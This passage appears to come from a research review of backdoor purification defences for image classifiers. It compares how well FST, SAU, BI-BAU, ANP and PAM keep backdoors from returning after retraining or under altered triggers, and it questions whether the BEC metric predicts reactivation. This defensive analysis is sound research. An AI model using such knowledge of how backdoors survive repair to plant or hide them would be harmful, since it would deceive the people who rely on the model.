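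Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is based on this explanation. During the repair, it computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which drives the purified network farther from them. On the Blended attack, increasing the size of that step from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, but also lowered clean accuracy after the repair from 94.0% to 92.0%. This is better evidence for the explanation than the mixtures alone, because Min and colleagues changed the distance and the backdoor's return changed with it.

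An experiment on BI-BAU supports the same conclusion. Averaged over four attacks, plain adversarial training left an ASR of 5.3%, which rose to 65.7% after retraining. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues then tried adding two terms, one that makes the training images resemble triggered ones and one that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. With both terms, the ASR after retraining was 6.8%. They did not test the terms separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from moving the weights.

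### Altered triggers

In a 2024 paper, Mingli Zhu and colleagues altered the trigger slightly without changing the purified networks. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over seven attacks rose from 2.4% to 96.5% for networks purified with FST, and from 2.1% to 91.5% for those purified with SAU. Results from the same test on clean networks weaken the evidence these increases give that the backdoors had survived almost intact.

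| Network and data | Clean | Purified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 points |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 points |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 points |

Much of the effect on CIFAR-10 is therefore ordinary adversarial weakness. Small, carefully chosen changes can push most images into a chosen class even if the network never had a backdoor. FST's ASR rose by 94 points but ended only 11.5 points above the clean network's, and I-BAU's average ASR, 84.8%, was slightly below the clean network's. The purified average also includes some failed repairs, since Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 57.2% before anyone altered the trigger.

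The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is stronger. Its 200 classes may make it harder to force a clean network to assign images to any one class, and so make a remaining backdoor easier to detect. The size of the permitted alteration matters for the same reason. When it was large enough, the ASR approached 100% against every defence, so the test could not rank them.

When the tester could see a network's outputs but not its weights, the averages on CIFAR-10 were 57.0% for clean networks and 59.9% for purified ones. Networks purified with FST (55.3%) and SAU (43.2%) resisted better than the clean networks.

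The altered inputs in the first version of Min and colleagues' test also fooled clean networks, so they revised the search to avoid changes that fooled a network given the idealised repair. The revised test raised the ASR of purified networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean ones. The search itself partly accounts for the small effect on clean networks, but the result still shows that some alterations work on purified networks and not on clean ones, which general adversarial weakness would not explain.

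### Does the BEC predict a return?

If a high BEC means that a backdoor is dormant, it should also mean that the backdoor is easy to reactivate. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models trained to forget information. It treats a CKA close to 1 between the original and altered models as a sign that the forgetting is reversible.

For each attack, Mingli Zhu and colleagues compared the BEC of networks given different defences with their ASR under altered triggers, and found a strong correlation "in most cases". They used six defences, so each correlation is based on about six points. With so few points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation above 0.81 or below -0.81 about one time in twenty. FT-SAM and FST are also a clear exception in the averages, since FT-SAM's BEC was well below FST's but their ASRs under altered triggers were 96.0% and 96.5%.

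The 2026 results fit the idea less well. The next table shows that paper's rescaled BEC beside the ASR after retraining. The averages cover the seven attacks that have both numbers.

| Defence | BEC, BadNets | ASR after retraining, BadNets | Average BEC | Average ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 0.173 | 96.9% | 0.115 | 80.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.164 | 88.6% | 0.136 | 71.2% |
| ANP | 0.617 | 3.6% | 0.485 | 44.1% |
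| BI-BAU | 0.150 | 3.6% | 0.108 | 9.6% |

SAU and BI-BAU have similar BECs, but the backdoor returned almost completely in one network and hardly at all in the other. On WaNet, their BECs are also almost identical, but the ASRs after retraining were 96.1% and 12.8%. ANP has by far the highest BEC, yet on BadNets it resisted the backdoor's return as well as BI-BAU did.

One possible reason is that the papers used different tests. An altered trigger has to work through the network's existing weights, which also produce the activations that the BEC compares. Retraining changes those weights, so the result of a retraining test depends on something the BEC doesn't measure. But the difference in tests can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 test with altered inputs gave similar results for BadNets, with ASRs of 42.1% for SAU, 2.8% for BI-BAU and 2.4% for ANP.

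The BECs and the reactivation results may also come from separate runs. BI-BAU's network for BadNets had a clean accuracy of 88.06% in the paper's main comparison and 83.74% in the reactivation experiment, so these were probably different networks. The paper doesn't specify which one the BEC describes. Separate runs could explain one or two odd results, but they are less likely to explain the gap between SAU and BI-BAU, which appears for all seven attacks.

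Similar activations can also come from different weights. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs 0. In the backdoored network, the trigger gives an input of 5 and the threshold is 1, so the activation is 4. One repair raises the threshold to 5, and another reduces the input to 0. Both bring the activation to 0, so any measure based on activations gives the same result for both. But if later training lowers the threshold by 1, only the first neuron responds to the trigger again. SAU's repairs may resemble the first kind and BI-BAU's the second, though neither paper tested this.

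Some measures of what remains of a backdoor may predict its return better than the BEC does. In a series of increasingly thorough repairs, Fu and Gao found that the ASR after one round of retraining closely followed how much trigger-related activity was left in the adapter (rank correlation 0.986). The total size of the adapter's weights did not matter.

### Passing one test and failing another

A reactivation test can contradict a t-SNE plot that suggests a backdoor is gone. FT-SAM's plot for the Blended attack with 10% poisoning showed the triggered images dispersed. Min and colleagues tested FT-SAM against the same type of attack at the same poisoning rate and found an ASR of 0.8% after the repair and 32.2% after retraining, compared with 8.1% for a clean network. They used a different blended pattern and did not test the plotted network, but dispersed points don't guarantee a lasting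 repair. FST's plots showed a separate cluster of triggered images, and its high ASR after retraining supports the suspicion that the cluster was a remnant of the backdoor.

The test also avoids the choices of layers and neurons that complicate the BEC, because its result is an ASR, which means the same thing for the purified network and the clean one. However, it does not show where in the network the remnant is, and, like any measurement of the ASR, it requires the trigger.

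A network that passes one test can still fail another. After the idealised repair, the ASR for Refool was 4.3% with altered inputs but 70.8% after retraining. After repair with PAM, the ASR for Refool on traffic signs was 0.05% with altered inputs and 91.3% after retraining. Resistance to altered inputs suggests that it is hard to find an alteration that makes the network predict the target class with its existing weights, but a small change to the weights may make this easy again. The ASR can also be higher with altered inputs than after retraining. After ANP repaired a network attacked with Blended, it was 37.3% with altered inputs and 27.5% after retraining. Retraining teaches the network the original trigger again, so it doesn't test whether some other pattern already makes the network predict the target class.
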